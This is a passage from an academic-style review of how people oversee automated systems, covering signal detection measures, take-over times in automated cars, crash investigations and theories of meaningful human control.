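| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | 0.82 |
| Errors missed per 1,000 reports | 10 | 25 |
| False alarms per 1,000 reports | 190 | About 48 |

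The inspectors are almost equally good at telling bad reports from good ones, but the night inspector is far more reluctant to act. A manager who looked only at how many errors each inspector caught would think the night inspector was worse at noticing them and might order more training. If the manager looked only at overall accuracy, they would prefer the night inspector, who misses half of the errors but is right about 93% of the time, compared with 80% for the other inspector.

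The same formulas give a rough answer about the tutored drivers if switching to manual driving in an unsafe situation counts as a hit. In the first session, d′ was about 1.5 with the tutor and 0.8 with the brochure, so the tutored drivers were better at telling safe situations from unsafe ones. Two weeks later, d′ was about 2.1 in both groups, but the criterion was about −0.6 for the tutor group and close to zero for the brochure group. The tutor therefore seems to have had a lasting effect on drivers' caution but not on their judgement. This calculation pools everyone's decisions, and the last session had only 11 people in each group, so a larger experiment could easily give a different result.

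Sensitivity also depends on the equipment. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether the relevant cues are available to overseers and whether overseers can detect them. The pilot with one light has no cue to separate moving wheels from locked ones, and so must respond to both at the same rate. The hit rate then equals the false-alarm rate, and d′ is zero. A more cautious pilot would abandon a larger share of dangerous landings, but an equally large share of safe ones. The designer has to add information to raise d′. When the information is already there and people overlook it, training is more likely to help.

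### Why reluctance is not the same as bad intentions

The night inspector's high criterion could be a sensible response to the job rather than laziness. Compared with the day inspector, the night inspector misses 15 more errors per 1,000 reports but avoids about 142 false alarms. The day inspector's approach is better if a missed error is more than about nine and a half times as bad as a false alarm, and below that ratio the night inspector's is better. Someone checking radiation doses should probably act like the day inspector, while someone checking film recommendations can let more errors through.

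*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the general rule for the best threshold:

β* = [P(sound) / P(faulty)] × [(value of passing a sound case + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

The person should act once the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a faulty case as from a sound one. If 5% of cases are faulty and the two sums of values and costs are equal, β* is 19, so the person should act only on strong evidence. If a miss matters more, β* falls. An inspector's criterion might therefore reflect the employer's instructions, the inspector's estimate of how common errors are, or reluctance to fill in forms. The value of c is the same whatever the reason, so it does not measure intention.

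The formulas also treat every decision as a choice between acting and not acting, but real operators can often report a concern to someone else. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts cancelling something that breaks no written rule as a false alarm, and recommends raising the matter with whoever has the authority to decide. An assessor who recorded only cancellations would miss an operator who noticed a problem and correctly reported it.

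The way a machine presents its advice can also change the criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with "hypothesis-driven" AI, which helps people weigh the evidence for possible answers. People with hypothesis-driven support kept criteria similar to those of people working without AI. Recommendations could shift the criterion even when overall performance was much the same. A company that compared two such systems only on accuracy might not notice that one had changed which mistakes its staff made.

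But researchers do not all define hits and false alarms the same way. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice from an AI after first disagreeing with it, and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice. A low criterion in that paper means people readily follow the machine, whereas for the two inspectors it would mean they readily challenge it. Anyone comparing values of c between studies has to check what each study counted as acting.

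Sensitivity is also hard to estimate when real faults are rare, as they often are. If an inspector sees four errors and catches them all, the hit rate is 100% and *z* is infinite. A common correction adds half a case to the hits and one case to the total, giving 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. This makes the calculation possible, but four errors are still too few to be good evidence, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends estimating sensitivity across several tests. An employer using these measures would probably have to plant known errors in the work, because calculating a hit rate requires knowing how many errors there were.

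## Whether operators can act in time

Someone who checks written reports can usually correct an error whenever they find it, but a driver who sees the car heading for a barrier may have two seconds to act. Noticing the danger helps only if the driver also has enough time, a way to intervene and permission to use it.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

In 2012, the engineer Frank Flemisch and a group of colleagues proposed a framework for people and machines that share a task. It has four parts:

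- Ability is having the means or skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. It includes resources such as time and tools.
- Authority is what the rules or the design let someone do.
- Control is influencing a situation so that it develops the way the controller prefers.
- Responsibility is a duty that someone has beforehand, and being answerable for the result afterwards.

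Ability combines causal power and self-control with some of the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues list separately. The main rule of the framework puts three of the parts in order:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should have more responsibility for a task than authority over it, or more authority than they can handle. If a company makes a delivery robot's supervisor responsible for keeping it out of traffic, it must also let the supervisor stop the robot, and the camera picture must arrive early enough for the supervisor to stop it before it enters traffic.

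Control is not in the ordering because a person with both ability and authority may still do nothing. The framework treats control separately, on the principle that whoever has more control should carry more of the responsibility. However, people may also blame someone who exercised no control, such as a bystander who could easily have helped someone in danger.

The order can break in two places. A supervisor who is responsible for every collision but needs a manager's permission to stop the robot has more responsibility than authority. If the supervisor may stop the robot at any time but sees the picture three seconds late, authority exceeds ability. In the extreme case, a machine does the whole task while a human keeps all the responsibility.

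Things can also go wrong when the person's idea of who is in control doesn't match what the machine is doing. Either nobody steers, or both steer and work against each other, which is irritating but easier to fix. In HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars, the designers therefore made the automation keep driving until it detected clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as force on the steering wheel or a pedal. If the driver did not respond, the car brought itself to a safe stop.

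The HAVEit designers knowingly broke their own rule in one case by giving the driver more authority than ability. In an emergency that left a human too little time to react, the car could take control, but the driver could still override it, as the law required.

The framework does not include a way to measure ability. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, add that control requires minimum levels of ability and of freedom from other influences. Below these minimums, a person may have influence but not control. They do not quantify either minimum, so an assessor has to look to experiments and accident investigations.

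### Moral crumple zones

After an accident, people may hold the nearest operator responsible for more than that operator could control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such an operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator, by taking the blame, protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the automation returned control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, a condition called a stall. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But when the nose was very high, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started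 again.

The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. The pilots had full authority and much more time than a driver would have. They did not understand what was happening, partly because the warning discouraged the correct action. American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand. One mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

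Elish finds the same pattern in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. A presidential commission criticised the plant's systems and management, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been "a minor incident".

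Elish accepts that the operators' actions made both accidents worse. Not every accident follows the pattern. The press blamed the computer for the Therac-25 radiation machine's accidents, probably because investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public. Elish expects moral crumple zones to appear mostly soon after a highly publicised accident.

A few famous accidents cannot show how often operators take unfair blame. Calling someone a moral crumple zone also assumes that they could have done little to prevent the accident. If an ordinary pilot could easily have saved the aircraft, blaming the pilot would be less unfair. Applying the concept therefore requires separate evidence about what people in that position can do.

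### How long drivers take to take over

Most of that evidence concerns cars. In a 2017 experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control. In their 2023 work on designing automated vehicles, Calvert and colleagues cite this range as a challenge. However, the drivers were not in an emergency, so the slowest may have seen no reason to hurry.

The largest later meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), gives a shorter typical time. It combined the results of 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from the alarm or the start of the danger until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers in the slowest condition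 had a 60-second countdown.

The two ranges are not directly comparable because Eriksson and Stanton's covers individual drivers, while the one in the meta-analysis covers group averages, which don't show how slow the slowest people were. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
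| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| Second take-over instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Audible alarm instead of a visual one* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer experiments.

The first row suggests that take-over time is partly a choice. Drivers with more time often check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a driver's ability to act quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver who takes eight seconds may have been unable to react sooner or may have been acting carefully.

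In several experiments, drivers under time pressure took over quickly but braked or steered too hard. The average reaction time may be an underestimate, because it leaves out drivers who did not react at all.

Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, compares the meta-analysis with 1,143 take-overs that four manufacturers recorded in real cars. These took only 1.14 seconds on average. Manufacturers' test drivers are trained to expect problems, so this doesn't prove that ordinary drivers are quicker on real roads.

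### Seven seconds at 120 km/h

Researchers call the time between a takeover request and the danger the time budget. For example, a level 3 car travelling at 120 km/h, or about 33 metres per second, might ask the driver to take over seven seconds before it would reach a stationary vehicle. Liang and colleagues list an experiment with this speed and time budget, in which the younger drivers, while talking on the phone in heavy traffic, took 3.66 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds.

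Assume that the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes, and that braking then reduces its speed by 8 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. The distance it needs to stop is

33.3² / (2 × 8) ≈ 69 metres

At its original speed, the car covers that distance in 2.1 seconds. The driver must therefore start braking within 4.9 seconds of the request.

| | Average driver | Driver slower than 95% of others |
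|---|---|---|
| Take-over time | 3.7 s | 6.0 s |
| Distance left when braking starts | 111 m | 35 m |
| Result | Stops 42 m short | Hits the vehicle at about 85 km/h |

The slower driver's time comes from assuming that take-over times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. On that assumption, about 14% of drivers would start braking too late, although the average driver needs only about half of the seven seconds.

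If the time budget were ten seconds and take-over times stayed the same, fewer than 1% would be too late. But drivers might use some of the extra time. If their average take-over time rose by the 1.35 seconds in the meta-analysis and the spread grew in proportion, about 6% would be too late. Even then, the longer warning would prevent more than half of the crashes.

The example leaves out that real drivers can often steer round an obstacle and that many cars start to slow down by themselves. It is meant only to show why comparing the time budget with an average is not enough. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages cannot establish which time budget is safe.

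The studies in Liang and colleagues' review recommend time budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. From ten of them, the reviewers calculated that drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and that the recommended budgets left another 6 seconds to deal with the situation. If the warning comes very early, a driver who sees no danger may treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that cars should predict each driver's take-over time and adjust the warning to suit. To do this, a car would have to measure the driver's attention, and the reviewers describe using cameras or heart-rate monitors for this as an emerging method.

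### What monitoring does to attention

A level 2 car may not ask for help, so the driver has to watch the road and notice the danger. People find this kind of watching difficult. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour. On ships that hold their position automatically, operators described their work to researchers as "99% boredom and 1% panic" (Calvert et al., 2023).

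Flemisch and colleagues describe an "unsafe valley" between levels 2 and 3, where the automation is good enough that drivers stop paying attention but not good enough to cope without them. The evidence that drivers stop paying attention is not uniform. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on how partial automation affects drivers as mixed.

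The best-known attempt to combine evidence from several kinds of work is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by the psychologist Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, including Christopher Wickens. They compared lower and higher degrees of automation, counting a machine that recommends an action as more automated than one that only interprets information, and a machine that acts as more automated still.

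With more automation, people performed better when the machine worked properly but worse when it failed. Their workload tended to fall, but they also had less situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when the automation went beyond interpreting information to choosing actions.

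Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study industrial control rooms, challenged these conclusions. They tested licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find the trade-off. They argued that results from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to complex work, in which trained crews have many sources of information.

Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test. In their view, it used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance, assessed situation awareness badly and may have had too few participants. They also pointed out that the operators' own ratings partly supported the lumberjack effect.

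One experiment that finds no effect does not outweigh 18 others, especially if it was too small to detect one. But the 18 experiments do not show how large the effect is for an expert crew in a real control room. A designer who wants to automate decisions should therefore treat worse performance after a failure as a risk and test for it with the people who will do the job.

### Three crashes

Calvert and colleagues used three crashes to argue that partially automated cars can leave a gap in control, in which neither the car nor the person can deal with an emergency. In Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver assistance system, drove into the side of a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. In Arizona in March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. In California in May 2018, a Tesla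 on Autopilot hit a parked police car, and the driver had minor injuries.

In all three cases, the automated system had operational control, because the drivers were not steering or using the pedals. Calvert and colleagues point out that from this viewpoint there was no gap in control, at least on paper, because the car could either keep control or pass it to the driver. The problem appears only when an assessor asks whether the driver was ready. Calvert and colleagues argue that assigning a person to control a car does not make that person able to do it.

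Calvert and colleagues conclude that none of the cars was under meaningful human control. Tracking failed because the cars did not respond to the obvious human reason to brake, and tracing failed because neither drivers nor designers had both the understanding and the sense of responsibility it requires. They explain the drivers' inaction with research showing that people monitor badly and react slowly when they have little else to do.

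They cited early official reports for the Florida and Arizona crashes and police statements in the press for the California crash. The final reports of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, differ in some details.

| | Calvert and colleagues | Final official findings |
|---|---|---|
| Florida: the car | An "impaired sensor" seemed to cause problems | No fault; the car's automatic braking was not designed for crossing traffic |
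| Florida: the driver | State unknown | Inattentive because of over-reliance on the automation |
| Arizona: the car | Detected the pedestrian 6 s before impact but ignored her as a false alarm | Detected her 5.6 s before impact but kept changing its classification of her |
| Arizona: the driver | Braked less than 1 s before impact | Took the wheel just before impact and braked afterwards |

The correction about the sensor matters for deciding who should have done what. The car worked as its designers intended and still could not handle the situation, whereas a broken sensor would have been a fault to repair. Calvert and colleagues' summary table matches the final report on this point, but their text does not.

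The final findings also suggest that both drivers would have had time to act if they had been watching the road. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, concluded that the lorry in Florida should have been visible for at least seven seconds. That is well over twice the average take-over time in the meta-analysis, even after adding the extra half second or so that drivers in those experiments needed without an alarm. In Arizona, the driver was looking at a mobile phone, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact.

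This weakens the claim that the drivers *could not* act, but does not refute it. Each driver could probably have reacted at any given moment if they were looking at the road, but the research on monitoring gives reason to doubt that they had the ability to keep looking for hours with almost nothing to do. Choosing to look at a phone is different from losing concentration, however, so the Arizona crash may also have been a failure of intention.

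The NTSB blamed the companies as well as the drivers. It found that Tesla's design had let the driver in Florida disengage for long periods. It criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its test drivers ineffectively and doing too little about their tendency to trust the automation. Uber had also reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

Elish discusses the Arizona crash as a possible moral crumple zone. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver had some control over the outcome, so the blame was not simply misplaced, but the driver was the only one to receive a criminal sentence and had the least influence over how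 the job was designed.

The California crash is much harder to judge. Calvert and colleagues mention unclear road markings as a possible but unconfirmed cause. The NTSB did not publish a comparable report. NHTSA later included the crash in a wider investigation of Teslas that had hit stationary emergency vehicles. Without evidence about what the driver was doing, nobody can say whether the driver lacked time, attention or knowledge.

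Three such cases also cannot show how common gaps in control are. Calvert and colleagues chose well-publicised crashes, whereas the vast majority of recorded accidents with automated vehicles happened below 10 mph and caused little or no damage. The sample leaves out every case in which a driver noticed the danger and braked in time. It also includes no comparable drives without automation, and Calvert and colleagues concede that human drivers might not have prevented these crashes either. The cases show that someone can be formally in charge of a car while nobody is ready to act. The paper extends that conclusion to all cars at levels 1 to 3, which requires other evidence.

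### Feeling responsible and being able to act

After the Arizona crash, a court had to judge the driver's responsibility. Faas and colleagues instead investigated how responsible operators *feel*, in their drone experiment, *Don't blame me*. Participants had one, two, four or six available actions, and the last flight ended in a crash whatever they chose. The researchers registered their plan in advance and excluded six of the 280 people recruited because their data were unusable.

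Participants then rated statements about the crash from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statement for responsibility was "I was responsible for the crash of the drone". The statements for causal connection included "I could have prevented the drone from crashing", and those for knowledge included "I could have foreseen the crash of the drone". Participants with only one action, and so no meaningful choice, gave lower ratings than the others on all three measures.

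Faas and colleagues used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the ratings together and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. A larger value of the test statistic, H, is stronger evidence of a difference. Dividing H by one less than the number of participants gives the share of the variation in rank associated with the number of available actions.

| Participants' judgement of their own | H | Share of variation |
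|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 98.87 | 36% |
| Causal connection | 58.58 | 21% |
| Knowledge | 18.56 | 7% |

The number of actions was therefore much more closely related to how responsible participants felt than to how much they thought they had known. Participants with no meaningful choice took less responsibility themselves but did not clearly pass it to anyone else. They blamed the drone's developer no more than other participants did.

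Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice, but the final flight suggests that people can also feel responsible without one. Nobody could have saved the drone, so a participant with six actions was no more able to prevent the crash than a participant with one. Yet the participants with several actions felt more responsible. They were responding to the choice they seemed to have, or perhaps to their real influence on the earlier flights.

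Asking operators whether they feel responsible therefore cannot show an employer that they can prevent accidents, because a control panel full of useless options might produce the same feeling. Faas and colleagues warn against giving operators such pseudo-choices, but the final flight in their experiment offered only pseudo-choices. A better test of ability would replay the same emergencies with and without the operator's commands and compare the number of crashes.

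## What operators intend, and whether the system responds to it

An operator who has the time and the means to prevent an accident may still not want to. Control therefore depends on whether the operator wants what the job requires, which Sterz and colleagues call having fitting intentions. It also depends on whether the machine behaves as people intend.

In a hypothetical case, two delivery robots are outside a school as the children come out. The first robot's supervisor wants it to keep well away from the children, but its software reacts only to objects directly in front of it, so it weaves between them. The second robot's software keeps it clear of crowds, but its supervisor is behind on deliveries, turns that function off and sends it straight through. An inspector who asked only about the supervisors' intentions would approve of the first supervisor and miss the fault in the robot,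 while one who checked only whether each robot did what its supervisor wanted would find that fault but have no complaint about the second robot driving through the crowd.

### What tracking requires

The tracking condition concerns how the machine behaves, but it covers the reasons of more people than the operator. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) requires a system to respond to the relevant people's relevant reasons for acting or not acting. Its behaviour should change when those reasons change. Parents and the city council also have reasons to keep robots away from children, so a robot that obeys the hurried supervisor could still fail the condition.

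The word "system" here covers the vehicle, the people who use it, the road, and the laws and customs of traffic. A car that stops at a red light is responding to the intentions of the people who planned the junction. The operator is part of the system and should also respond to reasons, so a reckless supervisor counts against tracking. However, an assessor who judged only the system as a whole would not know whether to retrain the supervisor or repair the robot.

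Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the condition to the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida. If the driver had braked in time, the car would have stopped, so it responded to the driver's immediate intentions. But the driver also intended to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to that intention, because it did not avoid the lorry. It also failed to detect earlier that the driver was in no position to step in, when it could still have slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

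They conclude that more automation can increase human control, provided it makes the car respond better to the reasons that matter. A scale from full human control to full automation cannot express this, because on that scale giving the machine a task always reduces human control.

### The proximity scale

A driver may have several reasons for steering right, such as leaving the motorway, getting home, going to bed early and doing well at work the next day. The philosopher Donald Davidson called this the accordion effect, because a description of an action can stretch to include more of the reasons for it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons on a "proximity scale", according to how closely they influence what the system does.

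| Reason, from closest to most distant | Example | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate intention | Steer left now | Driver |
| Manoeuvre | Overtake the cyclist | Driver |
| Plan or goal | Reach the office on time | Driver or passenger |
| Law, social norm or value | Do not cross a solid line; protect human life | Lawmakers, society |

The scale combines Michon's layers of driving with the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between intentions for the present and plans for later. It adds laws, norms and values, which may belong to people who never enter the car. Designers can also have control in this sense if the car responds to their intentions.

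Closer reasons are usually simpler and nearer in time to the behaviour. More distant reasons work through closer ones. For example, a plan to get home takes effect only through a series of turns and stops. People can have a distant reason without any of the closer ones, as when bus passengers choose a destination and leave the driving to someone else.

How close a reason is to the system's behaviour depends on its order among the reasons, not on the delay before it takes effect. A command to steer a rover on Mars may take about 14 minutes to have an effect, but it is closer to the rover's movements than the mission plan is. Closeness also does not measure importance, which is a problem when reasons conflict.

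### A late passenger, a cyclist and a solid line

*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting. At its present speed, the car will arrive on time in 20 minutes. It then catches up with a cyclist travelling half as fast, on a road with solid double yellow lines that no vehicle may cross. There is no safe place to pass in sight, but the opposite lane is empty for the moment. Every two minutes behind the cyclist will make the passenger one minute late.

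Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer two rules a designer could use for such conflicts. The car should act on a reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one. Among the reasons that pass this test, it should act on the closest. Overtaking now would serve the passenger's plan but conflict with the law, which is more distant, so the car stays behind the cyclist.

The passenger, the cyclist, the lawmakers and any oncoming driver all have reasons that bear on this decision. Overtaking would save the passenger a few minutes, while the cyclist and the oncoming driver would share the danger and gain nothing. That is a good argument for putting their safety first, but it depends on who bears the risk, which the proximity scale does not show.

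Suppose instead that the road is visibly clear for a kilometre and the car can give the cyclist plenty of room. Waiting would now add little safety, but the law still forbids crossing the line, so the two rules give the same answer as before.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also invent two drivers to show how the rules would work. One of them, Lucy, chooses to drive herself home in thick fog, and the car lets her. When she fails to see a wreck in her lane, the car steers round it because her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. If a law had banned manual driving as unsafe, the car would not have let her drive.

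John reaches the same wreck later and knows he ought to stop, but he is tired and tries to accelerate past. The car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help. John's intentions don't fit his role, but the car tracks a social duty to rescue people. John has lost control of his car by Dennett's definition. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not advocating cars that enforce this particular duty.

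An obvious objection is that the theory requires a car to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people without establishing which those are, and so leaves its most important question open. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that this is a normative question on which reasonable people and policymakers may disagree. They reply that a theory should still give designers an objective framework for identifying and ranking reasons, because designers' choices could otherwise be arbitrary. They offer their two rules only as an example. These rules favour safety and social regulation over individual freedom, but other rules could give drivers more say.

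This is a fair defence of the scale as a design tool, but it is less help when an assessor has to decide whether a car is under human control. The car that waits behind the cyclist tracks the lawmakers' reasons but not the passenger's wish to hurry. Two assessors could therefore agree on everything the car did and still reach opposite verdicts. A verdict on tracking is incomplete unless the assessor says whose reasons counted.

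Their better answer to the worry that a car would need to understand human reasons is that the people in the system can supply the understanding, or designers can build the right response into the equipment. For example, a speed bump outside a school slows cars without needing to understand why they should slow down.

### What experts would have a car consider

Suryana and colleagues asked specialists which reasons an automated car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. They contacted 35 and interviewed 18 online, 12 from universities and six from industry. Their fields included motion planning, ethics, law and psychology. The researchers separately sorted the answers into four levels based on the proximity scale, then agreed on a final sorting. They identified 13 categories of reasons, which fall into four rough groups.

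| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Society | Obeying traffic law; behaving in ways that others find fair and polite; protecting the environment; treating people equally; adapting to local customs |
| Passengers and the trip | Efficiency; comfort; acceptance by users and the public |
| Safety around other people | Reducing risk; communicating and cooperating with other road users |
| Sharing the work with a driver | Monitoring the road continuously; giving clear takeover warnings; allowing for lapses in the driver's attention |

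Five of the categories, including environmental protection and takeover warnings, came from one expert each. The list therefore shows the range of reasons a designer might consider, not how widely experts support each one.

Four of the experts treated obeying traffic law as a moral baseline. Another wanted cars to match the speed of surrounding traffic if keeping to the posted limit would be more dangerous, but still wanted them to obey the law at roundabouts where local drivers ignore it.

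Suryana and colleagues conclude from the answers about the cyclist that safety should come first and that a car may depart from a rule when strict compliance would undermine other important values. The two rules don't settle such cases, because laws and values both lie at the far end of the scale. Someone would also have to decide whether punctuality is important enough to justify crossing the line.

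Ranking reasons by distance is also difficult because the experts interviewed sometimes treated efficiency as a matter of planning the trip and sometimes as a matter of not hesitating in traffic. Under the two rules, efficiency would take priority over a smooth, comfortable lane change if an engineer classed it as part of the plan, but not if the engineer classed it as part of the manoeuvre. Designers don't have a fixed place on the scale either, since they both build values into a car and program how it brakes.

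The study concerns reasons that would justify a car's behaviour rather than people's actual motives. To find out what drivers want, researchers have to ask them.

### What Tesla drivers said about their cars

Researchers in Delft interviewed 103 users of two level 2 systems, Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, a trial version that could also change lanes and make turns on ordinary streets. They recruited people mainly in North America, through Tesla groups on social media and by referral. The online interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. Later analyses left out four interviews in German. The questions weren't designed to test meaningful human control, so researchers had to search the other 99 interviews for relevant passages.

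In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) looked for passages in which drivers mentioned safety or trust while describing how the car accelerated, braked, changed lanes or kept to its lane. The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. The table shows the totals across the four tasks.

| How the driver felt | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
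|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Distrustful | 1 | 9 |

Drivers who felt unsafe always described behaviour they had not wanted. That pattern is partly a product of the method, because the researchers judged both the feeling and the behaviour from the same passage.

More surprisingly, about a quarter of the mentions of feeling safe also concerned unwanted behaviour. One driver felt safe because they kept a foot on the accelerator and could quickly override sudden braking. Another was impressed when the car moved into a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be. Drivers may therefore feel safe even when the car is not doing what they intend, because they can step in or because they trust the car's decisions more than their own.

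Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, returned to the interviews to assess both tracking and tracing. For tracking, they compared drivers' descriptions of four safety features with Tesla's specifications to see whether each feature met the manufacturer's expectations, and used drivers' comments about safety and trust to judge whether it met drivers' expectations.

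Blind-spot monitoring and lane-keeping met both drivers' and manufacturers' expectations in more than 80% of mentions. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. Some drivers credited them with preventing crashes, but others described cars that braked for nothing or failed to react to debris on the road. Sometimes a feature met only the manufacturer's expectations. For example, one car stayed in its lane, as Tesla intended, but passed so close to parked vehicles that the driver felt unsafe.

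The 2024 results cast doubt on this use of drivers' feelings. If drivers can feel safe when the car does something they did not want, their feelings are an unreliable sign of whether the car responded to their intentions.

To assess tracing, Suryana and colleagues examined whether drivers knew they had to stay alert with their hands on the wheel, were ready to correct the car and accepted responsibility for it. Thirty-nine drivers said they kept both hands on the wheel, and 13 said they kept one. Twenty-six said their alertness depended on the system, and 28 said the same about their readiness to correct the car. They were generally more relaxed with Autopilot, especially on motorways, than with Full Self-Driving Beta.

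Suryana and colleagues report that participants generally accepted responsibility, and nineteen drivers explicitly agreed that they had to keep control and responsibility. Misuse was still common, including putting weight on the wheel so the car would detect their hands. The researchers conclude that neither system fully meets the conditions for meaningful human control.

These results are preliminary evidence that drivers' intentions and behaviour can diverge. They are not a direct test, because nobody recorded the driving, and the counts do not show how many of the 19 were also among those who relaxed. The printed quotations about weight on the wheel describe people resting a hand on it or jiggling it, which is less clearly misuse than hanging an object from it. A driver may also accept responsibility for any crash without intending to watch the road.

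The opposite mismatch is possible too. One driver who accepted full responsibility kept their hands on the wheel mostly to avoid getting "dinged", or penalised. An observer would have seen the right behaviour, but the driver's main aim was to avoid a penalty rather than to reduce risk.

### Felt responsibility and perceived hazard

Suryana included both analyses in the 2026 dissertation. In one of its accompanying propositions, Suryana concluded from them that the only way to keep operators feeling responsible during automated driving is to ensure that they "continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous". Doctoral candidates at Delft have to defend such propositions against challenge, so this one may be deliberately provocative.

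The interviews support the weaker claim that drivers paid more attention when they expected trouble, as they often did with Full Self-Driving Beta in town. They give no clear sign that drivers stopped accepting responsibility when they relaxed.

The simulator experiment with 24 drivers, in another chapter of the dissertation, is a better test because drivers reported how responsible they felt after every run. In half of the automated runs, the driver and the software could both turn the wheel throughout. In the other half, the software switched off when the driver pushed hard enough, and gradually took over again once they stopped. Drivers felt more in control when they shared the steering, by about one point on a ten-point scale, but they did not feel clearly more responsible.

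Some drivers gave written answers that fit Suryana's proposition, saying they felt more responsible while overtaking or when they distrusted the car, and less responsible on a straight road or in light traffic. Others gave moral or legal reasons for feeling responsible, and one knew they were responsible even when not actively controlling the car.

Perceived hazard seems to be only one source of felt responsibility. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people felt more responsible when they had a choice of actions, even though they were in no danger themselves. Giving drivers real decisions may be better than keeping them worried, because constant worry would remove much of the benefit of automation.

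### How well can anyone measure intention?

After each automated run, the simulator drivers also rated whether the car had understood their intentions. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and measurements of the driving, but the data supported only one. The harder the driver and the software pushed against each other on the steering wheel, the less the driver felt understood. An assessor could use such measurements to find moments when a machine is not following its operator's intentions.

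The data supported neither of the two predicted links with felt responsibility. Suryana concludes that recordings of behaviour can capture some aspects of tracking, but that behaviour alone is not enough to infer tracing. Drivers' feelings of control can also be misleading, since those who reacted later to the danger tended to report more control, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

Interviews can reveal why someone acted and which aims conflicted. But people may misremember, or give the answer they think the interviewer wants. For example, asking whether they typically stay "fully attentive and alert at all times" makes the approved answer obvious. The findings also depend on how researchers interpret the answers. The 2025 Tesla analysis recommends that later studies have several people code the answers and compare the results.

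Behaviour is harder to fake, but the same action can reflect different intentions. A driver who does not brake may trust the car, may not have seen the danger or may not care. An inspector's reluctance to raise an alarm is similarly ambiguous. Combining methods can help an assessor rule out some innocent explanations, for example by showing that the driver saw the danger, knew the car would not stop and had time to brake.

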